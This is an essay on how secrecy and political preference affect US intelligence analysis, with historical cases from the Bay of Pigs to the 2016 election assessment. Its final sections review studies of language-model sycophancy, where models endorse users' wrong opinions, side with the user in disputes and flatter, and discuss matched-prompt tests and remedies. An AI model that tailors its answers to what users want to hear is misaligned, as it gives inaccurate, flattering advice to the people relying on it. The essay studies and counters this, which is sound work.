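If one agency suppresses an unwelcome finding, a rival agency that is willing to report it can protect it. This safeguard weakened in 2025. The CIA and ODNI fought over the clearance revocations, among other things, and the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments, though it later resumed some of that work. Separate assessments preserve disagreement, but without a joint text, policymakers can more easily read only the one they prefer. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that each agency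 had become a lily pad, and "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". Rivalry also protects findings little when the same president can remove the head of every agency.

The ombudsmen could not stop the dismissals, since they have no power to reinstate anyone. But the CIA's ombudsman kept asking analysts about pressure, and enough of them answered to give outsiders some evidence of what was happening. The office would be more useful if analysts knew more about it. In ODNI's 2022 survey, 37 percent of respondents did not know what their own agency's ombudsman did. Analysts' satisfaction with their immediate managers suggests that these managers also provided some protection.

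Reports to Congress worked only partly. Gabbard's office stopped briefing lawmakers on election threats in 2025. It also briefly stopped sending them intelligence reports twice, after the strikes on Iran and after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking. Clayton has resumed the election briefings. The survey results still reached Himes, but he was in the minority, and the Republican majority did little to examine the agencies during Trump's first two years back in office.

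Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Himes is due to chair the House committee from January 2027 and plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings and whether analysts have censored themselves. He is also trying to declassify internal reporting on the subject. His inquiry may reveal more about the motives for the dismissals, but it will begin more than a year and a half after the council's leaders lost their jobs.

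## What analysts miss when their own government's plans are secret

Analysts usually have little trouble working out what a president hopes to hear, but learning what the president is secretly doing is much harder. An analyst can study a foreign government for years without knowing that officers elsewhere in the same agency are trying to overthrow it.

### Who gets to know

An American official with a security clearance may see secrets up to a certain level, but only those needed for the job. Whoever controls the information decides who needs it. The most sensitive sources and operations have their own compartments, each with a code word and an access list. New members get a briefing and sign a secrecy agreement, a step officials call "reading in". People who aren't on the list may not know the compartment exists.

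A document's markings show how few people may read it. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, fought for 12 years to obtain a 1990 report on Soviet fears of an American attack. The report was Top Secret and carried the code words UMBRA and GAMMA, which identified especially sensitive intercepted communications. Other markings barred foreigners and contractors from reading it and let the agencies that supplied its information control who else received it.

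These rules exist to limit the damage from leaks and espionage. A foreign spy inside the CIA can betray only what he has access to. But an access list also determines who can catch a mistake, and the official in charge of a secret operation often has the most say over the list. He can easily imagine another reader leaking the plan, but is less likely to imagine that reader finding a serious flaw in it, because he doesn't think it has one. He can also leave out people he expects to object.

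Need-to-know rules keep a leader's preference from analysts only if the preference is as secret as the plan. That can happen, for example, when a leader negotiates privately with a government he denounces in public. More often, leaders announce the preference and hide the plan. President Kennedy warned in his inaugural address that the United States would oppose subversion anywhere in the Americas, but he didn't mention the exiles the CIA was training to invade Cuba. An analyst who knows the preference but not the plan feels pressure to please the leader and lacks the facts needed for useful analysis.

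Custom can keep analysts away from American plans even when no code word restricts access. Robert Amory, who headed CIA analysis until 1962, had his staff estimate when the Soviet Union could first have ten, 100 and 500 intercontinental missiles. Amory (1966), in *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview*, recalled that projected American numbers were "none of our business". Others compared the earliest date for 500 Soviet missiles with the American projections and found a "potential missile gap". In the excitement, he said, everybody dropped the word "potential". Kennedy campaigned on the gap and learned after taking office that it did not exist.

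### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA program to overthrow Fidel Castro by sending trained exiles into Cuba to organize and lead resistance groups. In November the planners switched to a conventional landing. About 1,400 exiles went ashore on April 17, 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them within two days. The CIA's inspector general, Kirkpatrick, had his staff interview about 125 employees, and his *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) described what had gone wrong.

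Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations, did not tell the CIA's analytic directorate about the plan. Amory blamed this partly on a tradition, from when operations were small, of telling as few people as possible. He also thought Bissell wanted to keep full control himself. Bissell borrowed a few of Amory's experts and swore them to secrecy, but they told Amory some of what was going on.

Amory was the duty officer at headquarters the day before the landing. He had told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that he knew about the operation and asked what to do if anything came up. Dulles answered that Amory had nothing to do with it. Amory, who had commanded an amphibious regiment in the Second World War, read the cables from places such as Uruguay and Nigeria, then went home and played five sets of tennis.

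Secrecy also divided the team that was planning the invasion. The chief of its section for collecting intelligence on Cuba could never enter the war room, for security reasons. He had no clearance for aerial photographs, and in the final weeks his staff could not read the incoming cables from the invasion planners' own agents. Nobody at the large base in Miami had clearance for the photographs either. Yet the operation was hardly a secret among Cuban exiles. A Cuban naval attaché who defected said they all knew that the CIA was backing one of their leaders, and complained of "entirely too many Americans running around the area waving money".

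Four officers inside the military planning section interpreted the intelligence for the invasion. Their work contributed to the conclusion that a landing would set off a popular uprising. The planners needed that conclusion because they could no longer claim that the exiles would join an effective guerrilla force. Kirkpatrick wrote that these officers were too deeply involved in the preparations to be entirely objective. He thought a senior specialist with no stake in the operation should have made the judgment. The journalist Peter Wyden, quoted in *A Review of "The Worst Covert Action of All"* (2008), called Bissell's refusal to use the CIA's own analysts "an isolation-within-isolation".

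Kent's office did write a relevant estimate, which concluded that Castro's hold on Cuba was growing stronger. Bissell used it repeatedly to persuade Kennedy that it was now or never. The estimate covered what would happen if things went on as they were, but not what Cubans would do if 1,400 exiles landed. If the analysts had known about the landing, they could have forecast that too. Bissell would then have found it harder to cite Castro's growing strength as a reason to hurry while counting on an uprising against him.

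Telling the analysts might still not have stopped the invasion. Amory said that Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew about it but said nothing, and that Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger kept quiet until the end. Kennedy had been president for only three months. Canceling the operation would have left him with a small army of angry exiles and exposed him to the charge that he had abandoned Eisenhower's plan to liberate Cuba. The CIA had staffed the project badly, with many officers who spoke no Spanish, though Amory believed the landing would have failed even with a better team.

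Only a handful of senior officers were allowed to read Kirkpatrick's survey, according to a later CIA article, and it angered them. But John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, changed the procedure. Amory recalled that from then on McCone asked the analysts to comment on every large covert operation. They could ask how many agents the CIA had in a country, and judged whether the government would fall if those agents all rose up at once.

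### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

After the Bay of Pigs, Amory attended a meeting on how to "harass and trouble" Castro without sending American troops. The meeting led to a special task force under the president's brother, Robert Kennedy. The covert campaign against Castro was under way when Soviet arms began pouring into Cuba in the summer of 1962.

The United States Intelligence Board's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), approved on September 19, concluded that the Soviets were arming Cuba mainly to protect Castro's government from what they and the Cubans saw as a danger of American overthrow. According to the estimate, placing nuclear missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but it would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking far greater risks than before. The day before the board met, McCone noted in *Telegram 77871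 from McCone* that the draft discussed medium-range missiles in detail.

The declassified record doesn't settle whether the drafters knew about the covert campaign. Amory's account suggests that senior analysts knew of large operations by then, but not that they told everyone who worked on the estimate. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) defends the estimate at length without mentioning the campaign, and the estimate doesn't mention it either. These omissions prove little, because officials who knew about a restricted operation could not have described it in a paper for readers who weren't cleared to know about it.

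If analysts didn't know how hard their own government was trying to remove Castro, that gap could have affected their judgment of whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Khrushchev rates the harm of losing Cuba at 50 and the harm of a dangerous confrontation with the United States at 100. He thinks missiles would protect Cuba but carry a 20 percent risk of a confrontation, so the expected harm of sending them is 20. If he sees only a 10 percent chance that the Americans will overthrow Castro without the missiles, the expected harm of leaving them at home is 5. If he sees a 60 percent chance, it is 30, and sending them is the better gamble. Analysts who knew about the American effort would have had a reason to use the higher figure.

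But the drafters already believed that Moscow feared an American attempt to overthrow Castro, and the Bay of Pigs explained that fear. They failed to see that the Soviets might respond with nuclear missiles, and Kent admitted that they "did not go on to argue" that the Soviets might try to strengthen the deterrent this way. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) cites historical research indicating that Khrushchev was very concerned about losing Cuba to an American invasion and considered the missiles' wider strategic value secondary.

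Kent himself explained that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought the Soviets must know how angry Americans were about Cuba, and Smith found no sign that anyone had checked this assumption. Hard evidence was also scarce. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before a spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could point to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three at most should have raised an alarm, and those arrived after the agencies had finished the estimate.

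McCone, who certainly knew about the covert campaign, had predicted in August that the Soviets would take the risk. Smith records that Ray Cline, who had replaced Amory as head of analysis, disagreed. If McCone was still consulting his head of analysis about large operations, Cline knew about the campaign too and still disagreed, so McCone's prediction may not show the value of knowing American secrets.

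### The Soviet war scare, 1983

In November 1983 NATO forces practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that Western intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. In two estimates, in May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts nevertheless said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda.

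*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that the Soviet fear of an American attack had probably been real and that the evidence available in 1984 did not justify analysts' certainty that it wasn't. By then the agencies knew that the Soviet security service, the KGB, had ordered its officers abroad to look for American war preparations. They also knew that Soviet missile submarines could launch at shorter notice than before. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but it acknowledged that some of its confidence came from information the 1984 analysts didn't have. Its sources included Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who had since defected to Britain.

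The board's executive summary blames the analysts for choosing a single interpretation and explaining away the facts that did not fit it. It does not attribute their error to ignorance of American plans. The analysts knew about the new American missiles in Europe, the invasion of Grenada and American aid to rebels fighting Soviet allies, and they had listed these among the reasons for Moscow's hostility. The board also recommended that the United States review how it managed military exercises and its own intelligence collection, so the analysts could have been unaware of a relevant secret flight or naval maneuver. The summary does not identify one that would have changed the estimates.

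The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible interpretation, estimate how likely it was, and estimate the harm if the United States wrongly rejected it. In an invented example, analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda, a 30 percent chance that it reflects a power struggle in Moscow, and a 20 percent chance that it is real. Wrongly rejecting either of the first two interpretations might do 5 points of harm, and wrongly rejecting the third might do 100. The expected harms are 2.5, 1.5 and 20, so the least likely interpretation deserves the most attention. Ignoring genuine fear does the most harm just before a large nuclear exercise, so an analyst who doesn't know the American schedule will probably underestimate that harm.

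Knowing more about American intentions could also have made this error worse. The board warned analysts not to assume that Soviet leaders must know the United States won't start a world war just because Americans know it. An analyst who had read the war plans and found no intention to attack might have been even more certain that the Soviet fear was fake.

Historians and former policymakers still argue over how serious the scare was, and its effect on American policy is also uncertain. The National Security Archive (2013) reports that President Reagan looked at the warning signs while the agencies remained divided and concluded that "maybe they are scared of us". Others in government had also kept that possibility under consideration. In June 1984, the national intelligence officer for warning summarized much of the worrying evidence in a memo, which the CIA's director sent to the president.

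### The assessment of the 2016 election

In December 2016 President Obama asked the intelligence agencies to assess Russian interference in that year's presidential election. They finished a highly classified version on December 30 and published an unclassified one in January 2017. The judgment that caused the most trouble was that President Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The access lists protected secrets about sources rather than American plans, but they created a similar problem.

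Much of the support for that sentence came from one CIA report. The CIA had obtained the information in July, but its director, John Brennan, restricted access so tightly that the agency did not formally circulate it until the week of December 19. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the drafters had seen the information earlier through a special unit that Brennan set up. Most other participants first saw it at their only meeting to review the draft together. Some important analysts and managers were not cleared for the most disputed parts. After the agencies finished the assessment, more than 200 officials received its most secret version, which makes the earlier restrictions hard to justify.

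The main authors had less than a week to write, and the other agencies had less than two days to coordinate the text with them, a process that can take months. According to the CIA review, there was no operational need for the hurry, and it raised questions about the White House's motives. Another possible motive was to finish the work before a new administration could drop it.

Agency heads were also far more involved than usual. Brennan arranged for the CIA to lead and for only the CIA, FBI, National Security Agency and ODNI to coordinate the text. This excluded the State Department's analysts, who had rejected the nuclear judgment in the Iraq estimate, and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Intelligence Council received the final draft only hours before publication. FBI leaders would take part only if the text included the Steele dossier, unverified claims about Trump and Russia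 compiled by a former British intelligence officer. CIA analysts objected, but Brennan sided with the FBI, and a summary of the dossier went into an annex.

The access rules did not hide the conclusion the agency heads expected. Newspapers had reported it on December 9, before work on the assessment began. One business day before the coordination meeting, Brennan told the entire CIA workforce that he and the heads of the FBI and ODNI had reached a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. Analysts could therefore learn their leaders' conclusion before seeing the most important evidence for it. The drafters consistently said they felt no pressure to reach a particular conclusion, but according to the review, Brennan's message risked stifling debate.

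The review found that the CIA and FBI should not have given the "aspired" judgment "high confidence", because it depended too heavily on one report. The National Security Agency's "moderate confidence" was closer to the standards. The assessment also left out credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won. But the review did not dispute the quality of the key report, and it found that the assessment's reading of an ambiguous clause best matched the original intelligence. It called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its method robust. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the review had found no reason to retract the claim about Putin.

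CIA director John Ratcliffe nevertheless presented the review as proof that senior officials had manipulated intelligence to harm Trump, The Contrarian notes. Ratcliffe had commissioned it from his own analysts, who had little reason to go easy on Brennan, which makes their favorable findings about the assessment more believable. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, stresses how much attention the review gave to a single sentence. Fuller access might have lowered the confidence level and added a dissent or two, but it probably would not have changed the finding that Russia had interfered. The CIA says that before the 2024 election it gave designated analysts in all the agencies consistent access to restricted intelligence on election interference.

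### Would anyone notice when secrecy helped?

Investigators examined these four cases because something had gone wrong or a powerful person disliked the result, so the cases are a poor sample for judging secrecy. Suppose analysts write 200 estimates about countries where the United States is planning a covert operation, and half of the estimates come from analysts who know about the plan. These analysts slant 15 estimates because of what they know, while the uninformed analysts get 10 badly wrong because they don't know about the plan. An inquiry into the uninformed analysts' failures will find those 10. It won't find the 15 or so estimates they would have slanted had they known, because those look like ordinary competent work. Investigators would have to compare both groups' errors to see that secrecy had done slightly more good than harm.

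Agencies could try such a comparison, since access lists should show who knew about an operation when they wrote a forecast. No one seems to have published such a study. Any study would have to account for how officials choose whom to admit, since they may prefer analysts who already agree with them.

The estimate that Castro was growing stronger is the best candidate for one that secrecy kept honest. Kent's analysts, most of whom officially knew nothing about the invasion, judged Castro's position correctly, while its planners expected Cubans to rise against him. But Amory, who was responsible for the estimate, had learned a good deal about the plan informally, and the State and Defense Departments also agreed to the text. It also isn't clear that the finding was unwelcome, given how Bissell used it.

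Unlike Kent's analysts, the planners were also working day and night to make the invasion succeed, and that alone could explain their optimism. Separating the effect of knowing about the plan from the effect of being responsible for it would require forecasts from analysts who knew about the landing but had no part in it. Kirkpatrick wanted such a specialist to judge the chances of an uprising, and McCone later gave Amory's staff a similar role. Without comparing their forecasts with the planners', nobody can say how much that role helped.

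## What the record suggests for AI advisers

Comparing informed and uninformed advisers is hard with analysts but routine with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with one detail added, in a new conversation that has no record of the first. If the detail is the user's opinion, a consistent change in the answer shows how much the opinion affected it.

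### The same question with and without an opinion

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that Google's PaLM models would endorse plainly wrong sums when the user did, even though they rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models. Each model answered every question without a user's opinion, with a correct one, and with an incorrect one. Averaged over nine topics, an incorrect opinion overturned 19.5 percent of the answers that models got right without one. A correct opinion fixed 52.8 percent of the answers they got wrong.

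Hiding a user's opinion from a model can make the model less accurate. On average, models in this study got about 57 percent of the questions right alone. The published rates imply that a model at that level would get about 77 percent right after hearing a correct opinion and 50 percent after hearing a wrong one. If the user is right half the time, stating her opinion would raise the model's accuracy to about 64 percent. Models seem to recognize some correct answers that they can't produce unaided.

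But the model's agreement is then weaker evidence that she is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that when she is wrong, the model makes the same mistake 10 percent of the time if it isn't given her opinion and 35 percent of the time if it is. She is 85 percent likely to be right if the model agrees without having been given her opinion, but only 69 percent likely if it agrees after being given it. She would learn most by asking first without her opinion and then with it.

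Accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points with the expertise that users claimed. It would be reasonable for a model to treat a user's opinion as evidence, but then it should follow an expert further than a novice. An unnamed outside expert did have more influence. The wording "we think" had the largest effect, cutting average accuracy from 57 to 28 percent when the opinion was wrong. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may change the task, because it attributes the opinion to the model too.

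Policymakers often ask judgment questions that have no answer to look up. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including releases from autumn 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that any preference a model had for one option would cancel out. When the user said they had already settled on an option before asking whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

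Many newer models resisted users who ended a claim with "right?" but agreed readily when a user stated the preference without that word. Nearly every model agreed more with a tentative "maybe?". The newer models may have learned to resist "right?" but not the pressure behind it. A developer who tested only that wording would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

Users also reveal preferences without stating them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. The study compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without information from those conversations, using an AI judge to rate how readily each answer affirmed the user. Memory profiles, which are stored summaries of what a user has told the chatbot, produced the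 largest increases. A profile raised agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable even after artificial conversations involving no students, so long conversations may have some effect regardless of what they reveal about the user.

Profiles seem to matter less for questions with definite answers. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users' opinions lowered accuracy on philosophy questions by 14 percentage points on average, but adding personal details did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with wrong beliefs. Deleting a profile would probably help policymakers more when they want advice than when they want facts.

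### Hiding the opinion, forbidding flattery and retraining

One remedy is to turn the user's claim into a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and converted them into claims of varying certainty, for 440 versions in all. Two AI graders scored answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher than answers to the matching questions.

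The researchers then tried several ways of handling claims. The scores below come from their statistical model and have no everyday unit. A lower score means less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's claim | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the claim as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites the claim and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

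The last treatment, preference shielding with a go-between, worked best. It was the only one in which the answering model never saw the claim. However, the graders also counted flattery and validation, so some of the improvement may be in tone rather than judgment.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can ignore a preference once it knows about it. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing dishes, and gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B both sides' full accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled as the user's. Both models favored the user. For GPT-4.1, the average effect of the label was large enough to move the chance of siding with someone from about 1 percent to 99 percent.

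Telling the models not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 favor the other party, while Qwen still strongly favored the user. The researchers had tried a similar approach with decisions about loans and promotions, telling the models to answer as if they hadn't been told a person's race or gender. This moved the answers further from those of a copy that wasn't given this information. The same happened when the researchers included a version of the case without those details in the conversation and told the models to consider only that version.

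Giving the model a verdict from a fresh copy that hadn't been told which party was the user worked better. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 79 percent of the time, but the rate was 83 percent when the verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't, so some sycophancy remained. Christian and Mazor call this remaining sycophancy intentional, though that is a strong claim to base on a seven-point gap.

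Careful reasoning may achieve something similar without a blinded copy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on contested yes-or-no questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout agree with the user more and made two Claude models overcorrect. Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the average effect of the user's view close to zero for most models, though Gemma 3 still leaned toward that view and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested for this, still responded to real evidence. However, an average near zero can hide errors in both directions, and Christian and Mazor found many such errors in individual disputes.

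Developers can also train models to resist pressure. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that its training method improved truthfulness scores by 31.9 to 46.4 percent, compared with about 14 to 21 percent for a prompt-based alternative. Asking models to reason step by step often made them more sycophantic. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues trained five base models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, following the evidence and three other habits. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test with forms of pressure that the training hadn't included.

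Training can help when the preference can't be hidden, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model trained not to give way may become worse at changing its answer for good reasons. These studies use different questions and scores, so we can't tell from their figures whether training works better than hiding the preference.

### A test with matched prompts

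An intelligence service could test whether an AI model favors the answer its user wants by giving fresh copies of the model the same evidence and question in three prompts. One prompt would be neutral, one would say that the user hopes the answer is yes, and one would say that the user hopes it is no. Human analysts would remember the earlier prompts, so the forensic researchers had to compare different experts.

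Suppose the question is whether a foreign government will fall within a year. The copies give an average probability of 0.52 under the neutral prompt, 0.61 under the prompt favoring yes and 0.44 under the prompt favoring no. The swing between the last two is 0.17. The same evidence can't justify both figures, and a policymaker who reads only one of them won't know how much of it reflects her own hopes.

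Bhalla and Gligorić's measure, SWAY, is a close published relative of this test. It compares how often a model gives a particular answer when the user leans toward it and when the user leans away:

S = log₁₀(share giving the answer when the user leans toward it ÷ share giving it when the user leans away)

A score of 0 means the user's view made no overall difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user favored it. If 61 percent of answers were yes under one prompt and 44 percent under the other, the score would be about 0.14. On 500 questions about which of two written responses was better, Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.25. Scores generally rose as users sounded more certain.

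Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the service would need to run many copies of it. Suppose individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15. With five copies per prompt, the swing would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a swing of 0.17 could be due to chance. With 50 copies, the standard error would be 0.03, and a swing that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The service would also need many questions before it could say much about the model in general.

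A swing measures how much the prompt influences a forecast, but not how accurate the forecast is. If the model gave these three figures for 100 similar governments and 61 of them fell, the prompt favoring yes would have produced the best forecast. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would have no swing and be useless. A model with a fixed slant, for example toward expecting governments to survive, could also have no swing, because the slant would lower all three figures equally. Finding these faults requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. Testing the model on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but its training data may include the outcomes.

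The wording of the neutral prompt can also change the result. Parikh tried three neutral wordings of the same decisions, and average agreement ranged from 31 to 71 percent. The models looked mostly resistant to "right?" when measured against one wording and balanced when measured against another. Comparing the two slanted prompts with each other avoids this problem. Testers should also vary the wording, since developers may train a model to resist the phrases in a well-known test.

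### How far the comparison with analysts goes

Training an AI model on approval resembles an analyst's career incentives. Developers often have people or other models choose the better of two answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the chosen one. Dubois and colleagues cite a formal result by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that such training increases sycophancy if the answers it rewards tend to endorse the user's beliefs. Parikh also tested open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on preferred answers increased the effect of a stated preference on agreement from 19 to 42 points.

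However, secure tenure, which can free an analyst from worrying about promotion, wouldn't make an AI model less inclined to agree with users. The model learned to agree during training and gains nothing afterward by pleasing a particular user. Changing what training rewards might reduce this tendency. Developers can reward accuracy on questions whose answers they know, much as a good chance of being caught keeps advisers honest in formal models of advice.

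The power to retrain or replace a model resembles the power to dismiss an analyst but is greater. Analysts who see colleagues dismissed can still resign, complain to an ombudsman or talk to reporters. Someone who controls a model's training can change every copy at once, perhaps without outsiders noticing. An agency could guard against this by keeping the old version and comparing its answers with the new one's.

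Leaders can also switch to another AI supplier. *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a reposted news report, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, "woke". The remark doesn't show that he wanted its models to reach different intelligence judgments, but companies that want government business may still try to work out which answers are unwelcome, as analysts do after a colleague is dismissed.

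The wording of a request and a stored profile can reveal which answer a user wants, as a president's speeches do. An agency can delete the profile and rewrite the request, which makes preference shielding much more practical for models than for people. But a model's training data may include the speeches. If the model can detect that it is working for the White House, it may be able to infer which answer the president would welcome, even from a neutral prompt about whether Iran could soon build a nuclear weapon.

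Governments have rival agencies that can dissent, as the State Department's analysts did over Iraq. That protection weakens if every agency relies on the same AI model. Suppose three analysts each get a question wrong 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. A majority will be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. If all three instead repeat the answer of one model with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time. Their agreement will also look like confirmation, as the many reports from Curveball, a single source, did.

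A sycophantic model can also create false disagreement. In the matched-prompts example, a White House adviser who hopes for a collapse would get 0.61, and a State Department official who hopes for survival would get 0.44. Each would believe the evidence supported her side. Using models from different companies might help, but Parikh's results suggest that nearly all of them share the weakness.

### Answering twice

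An agency could give a model the options without identifying the one the policymaker prefers, as in the sanctions example, and also control the order in which the model receives information. A copy with no memory of the user would first receive a neutral question and the evidence, and record a probability. It would then receive the options and the relevant context, and record each change to its estimate and the reason for it. The policymaker would see the whole record.

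These invented figures show how the record might look for the adviser who wants to end aid to a foreign government:

| Information added | Chance of collapse if aid continues | Chance of collapse if aid ends |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question and evidence | 20% | Not considered |
| The two options | 20% | 50% |
| Secret American funding for the opposition | 30% | 60% |
| Conversation with the adviser, who expects a collapse | 30% | 72% |

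The options and the secret program both improve the forecast. The last change is suspicious because it followed a conversation with someone who wants a particular answer, though she may have made a good argument. Staff could check by giving another fresh copy of the model her argument without her opinion. If that copy also moves to 72 percent, the argument probably persuaded the model. If it stays at 60 percent, the model was probably deferring to her.

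An AI adviser has to answer before it sees the policymaker's preference, because Christian and Mazor's models couldn't reliably disregard information they had already been given. Someone other than the model should write the first prompt, because in the disputes the models rarely consulted a blinded copy of themselves, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

The procedure takes more computing and time because every question needs at least two rounds. A go-between who knows the policymaker's preference may also accidentally reveal it in the first prompt. The model can still be sycophantic in the second round, as GPT-4.1 was when it accepted favorable verdicts more often than unfavorable ones.

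A model's first answer can distort its second. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), researchers showed a model its first answer or hid it, then gave it advice from a supposed second model. As the title suggests, models can hold too firmly to a first choice but also yield too easily to criticism. The reason a model gives for changing its answer may also not be the real one, so the comparison with a fresh copy is worth the extra effort for important decisions.

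Skipping the second round would do more harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, tested two models with different amounts of the material they needed to answer questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 32 percent correctly with none of the material, 78 percent with half and 93 percent with all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45, 81 and 95 percent correctly. These results concern missing evidence, not hidden preferences, so they count against decision shielding but not preference shielding.

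A model may not need all the available information, however. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues had an AI judge look for errors in a text by checking it against its source. With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the judge found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the full source. This offers some hope for need-to-know rules, though someone must first identify the relevant material.

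Asking for missing facts can help too. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), instructions that encouraged models to ask about a user's circumstances made their first answers slightly less useful. After the models learned more, their second answers improved by 0.27 points on the study's scale, while second answers without those instructions became 0.11 points worse. Before forecasting whether a government will survive, an AI adviser could ask whether the United States plans to change its aid. The question would be safe as long as the reply listed the plans without saying which one the policymaker preferred.

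Hiding details that aren't evidence seems to do less harm. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) asked Claude to rank possible drug targets for four cancers from data about each gene, with and without the genes' names. Removing the names changed 16 percent of the top 20 choices, but Claude picked the same number of approved targets either way. There were only 11 approved targets across the four cancers, so the test could easily have missed a small loss.

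### Language models in intelligence work

American intelligence agencies already use language models. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) describes a tool similar to ChatGPT that the CIA built to help analysts use public information. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize public information. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in one year, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis.

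The CIA has also announced that AI wrote an intelligence report, according to Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*, which draws on a Politico story. Liberty Nation expects AI-written reports to be free of the political bias that officials have accused analysts of. The sycophancy experiments give little support for that expectation, because a model without political loyalties can still favor the views of whoever is asking.

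Some intelligence professionals have raised the problem. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence staff asks how to verify that language models meet Directive 203's standards, including independence from political considerations. Matched prompts would be one way to test for that independence. The newsletter post *When Generative AI Really likes you* (2026) warns fellow analysts about sycophantic output and predicts that getting users to be careful about it will be hard.

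Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. That would make sycophancy harder to notice. The analyst will often be the first to reveal a preference to the model, long before a policymaker sees the report. If he tells it that he expects a regime to fall and asks it to check his reasoning, he may get his own view back in more confident prose and count it as a second opinion. Distance from the White House would not prevent this, but he could ask the model how likely the regime is to fall before sharing his own estimate.
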